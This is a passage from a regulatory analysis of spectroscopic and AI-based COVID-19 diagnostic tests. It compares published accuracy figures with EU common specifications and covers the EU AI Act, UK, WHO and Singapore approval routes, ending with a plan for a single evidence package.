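Scientific validity is the link between what a test measures and the patient's condition. For a PCR test, the link between viral RNA and infection is well established. The maker of a spectroscopic test first has to say what the test measures. If a serum SERS test mainly measured uric acid and hypoxanthine, as the Trieste group's work suggests, its maker would have to show that these molecules change consistently in COVID-19, which an accurate classifier doesn't establish by itself.

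Analytical performance is how reliably a test measures its target, including its precision, detection limit and susceptibility to interference. The IVDR lets manufacturers omit measurements that don't apply if they justify doing so. The manufacturer of a host-response test could therefore omit the lowest detectable concentration of virus, but would still need to run experiments with different instruments, operators, storage times and contaminants.

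Clinical performance is how well a test's results match the patient's true condition when the intended users test the intended patients. *Regulation (EU) 2017/746 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the IVDR, requires makers to run a clinical performance study unless they can justify relying on other data. A new spectroscopic test would almost certainly need a study, because its accuracy cannot be inferred from data on existing PCR or antigen tests.

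### The common specifications

For some high-risk tests, the EU also sets common specifications, which are detailed requirements for sample numbers and accuracy. Manufacturers must meet them or justify a solution that is at least as safe and effective. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2022) contains the specifications for SARS-CoV-2, and the main minimum requirements are as follows.

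| Type of test | Infected samples | Sensitivity | Uninfected samples | Specificity | Samples that might cause false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid antigen | 100, from the first 7 days of symptoms | Above 80% | 300, plus 100 from hospital patients | Above 98% | 50 |
| Laboratory antigen | 100, from the first 7 days of symptoms | Above 85% | 300, plus 100 from hospital patients | Above 99% | 50 |
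| RNA (positive or negative result) | 100 | No fixed percentage | 500 | No fixed percentage | 20 |
| Total or IgG antibody | 400 | At least 90% after day 21 | 400, plus 200 from hospital patients | Above 99% | 100 |
| IgM or IgA antibody | 200 | At least 80% up to day 21 | 200, plus 100 from hospital patients | At least 98% | 100 |

IgG, IgM and IgA are types of antibody. RNA tests must also detect at least 99 of 100 samples that contain virus at three times the detection limit.

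These requirements apply to class D tests. The regulation is still in force, but *New Revision to MDCG 2020-16 Guidenance Document Released*, by the consultancy QbD Group, reports that the requirements no longer apply to SARS-CoV-2 tests in the lower classes. The European Commission's *MDCG endorsed documents and other guidance* still lists separate guidance on evaluating SARS-CoV-2 tests. A notified body would therefore probably still use the specifications as a benchmark, even though they aren't binding for lower-class tests.

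The EU's common specifications do not fit a test that doesn't detect RNA, antigens or antibodies. The relevant annex covers "markers" of infection, which could include a host response, but each of its tables concerns one of those three targets. The instructions for antigen and RNA tests must also name the target. A Raman model that bases its result on hundreds of wavenumbers cannot name a target in a comparable way.

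The antigen requirements are the nearest match for spectroscopic tests, because antigen tests also look for current infection and often run close to the patient. Several of these requirements would suit a spectroscopic trial well. Researchers must include naturally occurring viral loads instead of selecting strong positives, compare every specimen type with PCR on a nasopharyngeal swab (taken from deep in the nose), and test at least three samples of each relevant variant.

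Another, less helpful rule requires researchers to try to resolve any disagreement between the new test and the comparison test, for example with a third test. As noted earlier, rechecking only the disagreements favours the new test.

The minimum sample sizes are also small enough for an inadequate test to pass by chance. A rapid test passes if it detects at least 81 of 100 infections and gives no more than 5 false positives among 300 uninfected people. A test with a true sensitivity of 75% would reach the first target about one time in ten, and a test with a true specificity of 97% would have a similar chance of reaching the second.

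### Published results against the antigen thresholds

The table compares earlier spectroscopic results with the rapid-test thresholds of 80% and 98%. These are more lenient than the laboratory thresholds, which a fully automated instrument might have to meet instead.

| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal liquid saliva, clinic visitors | 68% | 73% | Misses both |
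| Finnish swabs | 61% | 64% | Misses both |
| New Jersey finger scan, later patients | 82% | 52% | Misses specificity |
| Barauna's swabs | 95% | 89% | Misses specificity |
| Brazilian terahertz breath test | 92.6% | 96.0% | Misses specificity |
| Kitane's extracted RNA | 97% | 98.3% | Meets both |

Specificity is the main obstacle. Kitane's test is the only one here that meets both thresholds, but its study had 280 patients in total, fewer than the 300 uninfected people that the specifications require. The test is also a laboratory method, and its specificity falls short of the 99% that laboratory antigen tests must exceed. The finger scan is included only for comparison because the specifications don't cover ordinary medical devices.

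### When the AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties for "high-risk" AI systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU product laws require an outside body to assess. These laws include the IVDR and the Medical Devices Regulation, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains. A saliva test in class B or C needs assessment by a notified body, so its classifier would be high-risk. The finger scan would probably need a notified body too. As in the United States, even a linear support vector machine would probably count as AI.

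The Act requires training and test data to be relevant to the system's intended purpose and sufficiently representative of the people it will test and the places where clinics will use it. The maker must also look for biases and gaps in the data. A maker that had trained its model only on visitors to one Montreal clinic in the winter of 2020–21 would struggle to show that its data represent vaccinated patients in Spain or Poland in 2028.

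The system must also log events automatically. For a saliva test, useful entries would include the instrument's serial number, the software version, the latest control result, the quality check, the score and the time. Staff could then trace the patients affected by a failed control. Makers and clinics must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

Human oversight means that a trained person can understand the system's limits, disregard its result and stop using it. The Act specifically mentions automation bias. But a doctor can't check a Raman spectrum by eye, so an override button would achieve little by itself. Effective oversight would require other evidence, such as symptoms or a PCR result, and clear rules for when to seek it.

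### Planned changes to the model

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the maker didn't plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A maker that expects to retrain its model for new variants should therefore describe the retraining data, tests and pass marks in its original file. Adding an influenza result would change the intended purpose and require a new assessment. The FDA's change control plans follow a similar principle.

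Even if retraining a model isn't a substantial modification under the AI Act, the maker may still need its notified body's approval for the change under the IVDR. The maker should agree with the notified body from the start on which changes need approval. Otherwise, it could finish retraining quickly and then wait months to release the update.

### The 2026 amendments

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which is now in force, amended the EU AI Act in July 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including diagnostics, now start on 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). A test that reached the market in December 2026 would have to meet the IVDR immediately but would not yet have to meet these duties.

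Sources differ on the original deadline. The *AI Digital Health Newsletter* from MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, gives it as 2 August 2026, but that was the deadline for most of the Act. AI in regulated products originally had until 2 August 2027, so the delay is one year (Chen's *EU AI Act Medical Device August 2028 Deadline* (2026)). When the Commission proposed the delay, many of the technical standards that manufacturers need were still missing (Sidley's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025)).

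Makers of products already on the market before the deadline can also keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk duties until they change it significantly. Retraining the classifier for a new variant could count as such a change, so this exemption may help less than it seems to.

Another amendment makes it easier to use sensitive personal data to detect bias. This could help makers of finger scans, who need to know whether accuracy differs by ethnic group or skin colour.

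The amendments kept medical devices under the high-risk rules, although the European Parliament had sought something close to an exemption. In March 2026 it voted to move the device laws to a different part of the Act, according to *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* by IPN, a Portuguese innovation institute. Most of the AI requirements would then have applied to devices through the device laws. The final agreement kept those laws where they were, so makers must follow both sets of rules.

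This could still change. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published in December, would simplify the device and diagnostics regulations. *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*, by the certification company DQS, describes a parallel plan from the Commission's health department that would exclude AI medical devices from the high-risk rules unless the Commission later brought them back. That plan doesn't appear to have become law by December 2026. Makers shouldn't count on it, especially since good data and logs would help them satisfy the IVDR and the FDA anyway.

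### Britain

Great Britain regulates diagnostics under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, while Northern Ireland follows the EU rules. In July 2021 the government added a scheme called Coronavirus Test Device Approvals (CTDA) to set minimum standards for the many COVID-19 tests on sale (UK government's *Statutory review of the Coronavirus Test Device Approvals (CTDA) process*). Reviewers examine the manufacturer's evidence on paper before a test can go on the market. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has run the scheme since May 2023.

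The government announced in July 2025 that it would abolish the scheme and use common specifications instead. MHRA's *COVID-19 test approval* describes draft 2026 regulations for the change, but the old scheme still seems to be operating. The agency updated its list of approved tests, *COVID-19 test validation approved products* (2021), on 2 December 2026.

For now, Britain has two approval routes for COVID-19 tests. The standard route covers molecular and antigen tests (MHRA's *Standard CTDA Pathway*, 2026). The accelerated route offers a shorter review for tests that have a CE mark under the IVDR and meet the common specifications (MHRA's *Accelerated CTDA Pathway*, 2026). Britain is thus adopting the EU's accuracy thresholds for COVID-19 tests just after the EU moved most of those tests out of the class to which the thresholds apply. MHRA considers the thresholds stricter than the current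 British requirements (*Consultation on common specification requirements for in vitro diagnostic devices*).

A host-response spectroscopic test appears to fall outside the scheme because it detects neither viral RNA nor antigen. It would still have to comply with the 2002 regulations, but these let makers of most professional-use diagnostics declare compliance themselves and register the product with the MHRA. A Raman saliva test could therefore face less checking before sale than an ordinary antigen strip, even though its signal is much harder to interpret. Hospitals would be wise to ask for an independent trial before buying such a test.

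Whether that gap closes depends on how the new rules define a COVID-19 test. If they cover only RNA, antigen and antibody tests, a host-response test would again have no specific accuracy threshold. MHRA's *Government response to the consultation on the Common Specification Requirements* reports that respondents mainly asked for clearer guidance on the transition, which would be especially useful to makers of spectroscopic tests.

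### WHO's emergency listing

WHO uses its Emergency Use Listing to tell governments and UN buyers that a product meets minimum standards for quality, safety and performance, based on the evidence available during an emergency. WHO doesn't authorise tests for sale in any country. Its *Invitation to manufacturers of in vitro diagnostics for Bundibugyo virus* (2026) says WHO mainly uses the procedure during a declared international public health emergency.

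The COVID-19 emergency ended in May 2023, and the tests are now moving to prequalification, WHO's ordinary and fuller assessment. Two antigen tests, SD Biosensor's Standard Q and ACON's Flowflex self-test, made this move in December 2025 (Outlook India's *WHO Prequalifies First Rapid Antigen Tests For COVID-19*). A spectroscopic COVID-19 test would probably have to follow the same route, if WHO agreed to assess that type of product.

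The 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda shows how the emergency route works. Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Zaire type, caused the outbreak.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 May | WHO declares an international emergency |
| By 29 May | WHO invites makers of nucleic acid tests to apply |
| By 19 June | More than 20 makers have shown interest, and WHO has invited full applications for five products |
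| 2 July | WHO lists the first test |
| By 7 August | WHO has listed two more |

The first listing came 46 days after the declaration, apparently for Cepheid's Xpert Hemorrhagic Fever Panel, a cartridge that runs on GeneXpert instruments. LabMedica's *WHO Emergency Listing Supports Rapid Molecular Testing for Ebola Outbreak Response* reports that many African laboratories already had these instruments and that the FDA had cleared the panel for use by the US military. The two products in WHO's *2 additional tests listed under the EUL for IVDs* (2026) also use PCR.

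This partly supports the argument for putting spectrometers in clinics before the next pandemic, since an installed instrument can speed up the response. But GeneXpert needed only a cartridge that could detect the virus's genetic material, whereas a spectrometer would have needed spectra from Bundibugyo patients. The maker of a spectroscopic test also couldn't have applied under that invitation, which covered only tests that detect nucleic acid.

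### Singapore's breath tests

Singapore went further than most countries in accepting tests based on chemical signals in breath. In May 2021 its regulator, the Health Sciences Authority (HSA), provisionally authorised two that were developed locally. The figures below come from HSA and use PCR as the reference standard.

| Product and company | Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
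| BreFence Go, Breathonix | Mass spectrometry | 85.3% | 97.0% |
| TracieX, Silver Factory Technology | Raman spectroscopy | 95.0% | 97.8% |

TracieX appears to be the handheld SERS breathalyser that Leong and colleagues tested. If so, it is an important exception to the general lack of authorised Raman tests for COVID-19, although its authorisation was provisional. In *Firm aims to ramp up production of breathalysers*, Chong (2021) reported that TracieX gave a result in two minutes and was authorised on 27 May. Chong also reported that Breathonix had tested more than 3,000 people at Changi Airport, an infectious disease centre and a site in Dubai.

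Both products exceed the EU's 80% sensitivity threshold for rapid antigen tests but narrowly miss the 98% specificity threshold. This shortfall matters at a border, where few travellers are infected. If 10 of 10,000 travellers had COVID-19, BreFence Go would find 8 or 9 of them and give about 300 false positives. TracieX would find 9 or 10 and give about 220. Around 96% to 97% of positive results would be wrong, so staff would need to check each positive result with another test.

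HSA required the companies to monitor accuracy and safety in use and to submit more data from their continuing clinical studies. BreFence Go entered a trial at a border crossing with Malaysia, where travellers also took the compulsory antigen test (The Kathmandu Post, *Singapore provisionally approves 60-second Covid-19 breathalyser test*, 2021). Silver Factory began testing TracieX at Changi Airport (Tani, *Singapore's COVID breath tests give results within 2 minutes*, 2021).

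Neither company appears to have published results from these border trials, and there is no clear public record that either product was fully registered. The results would have been useful because they could have shown how breath models perform on thousands of mostly healthy travellers. At the Malaysian crossing, however, accuracy could only have been measured imperfectly unless travellers also had PCR tests.

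Singapore's decision shows that a regulator facing an emergency may accept a signal whose molecular origin isn't fully known. The decision is weaker evidence that the tests worked well enough for routine use, because Leong's study used a case-control design and the decision came when countries badly needed faster screening.

### Building one evidence package

A maker could use one large trial for most of these authorities if it planned for their different requirements before enrolling anyone. The trial size calculated earlier, 139 infected and about 1,250 uninfected people, exceeds the EU's basic numbers for an antigen test, but the maker would still have to include enough hospital patients and people with other respiratory infections. It should also take a nasopharyngeal swab for PCR from everyone, even if the product uses saliva.

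A CE mark would probably be the most useful first authorisation outside the United States. Britain accepts many CE-marked devices, and Singapore shortens its review of products that certain foreign regulators have already assessed. The table applies to a saliva test used by clinic staff.

| Evidence | What one package could cover | What needs separate work |
|---|---|---|
| What the spectrum measures | The same experiments for every authority | A formal scientific validity report for the EU |
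| Instruments, operators, storage and interference | Most requirements everywhere | Heat, humidity and transport tests for the places where WHO's buyers would use it |
| Accuracy of the locked model against PCR | One trial at sites in several countries | Proof for the EU that participants resemble Europeans, and enough US patients for the FDA |
| Other respiratory infections | The same patients with influenza, RSV and other viruses | Extra patients where other infections are common |
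| Use by ordinary clinic staff | One usability study for most markets | A US waiver study with untrained operators, and translated instructions |
| Quality system and risk management | One system based on the international standard ISO 13485 | Audits or inspections by different bodies |
| Training data, software versions and accuracy in subgroups | One technical file for the FDA and the EU | Logging and human oversight for the AI Act, and a change control plan for the FDA |
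| Performance after launch | One monitoring database | Different reporting deadlines, and any extra studies that HSA or WHO requires |
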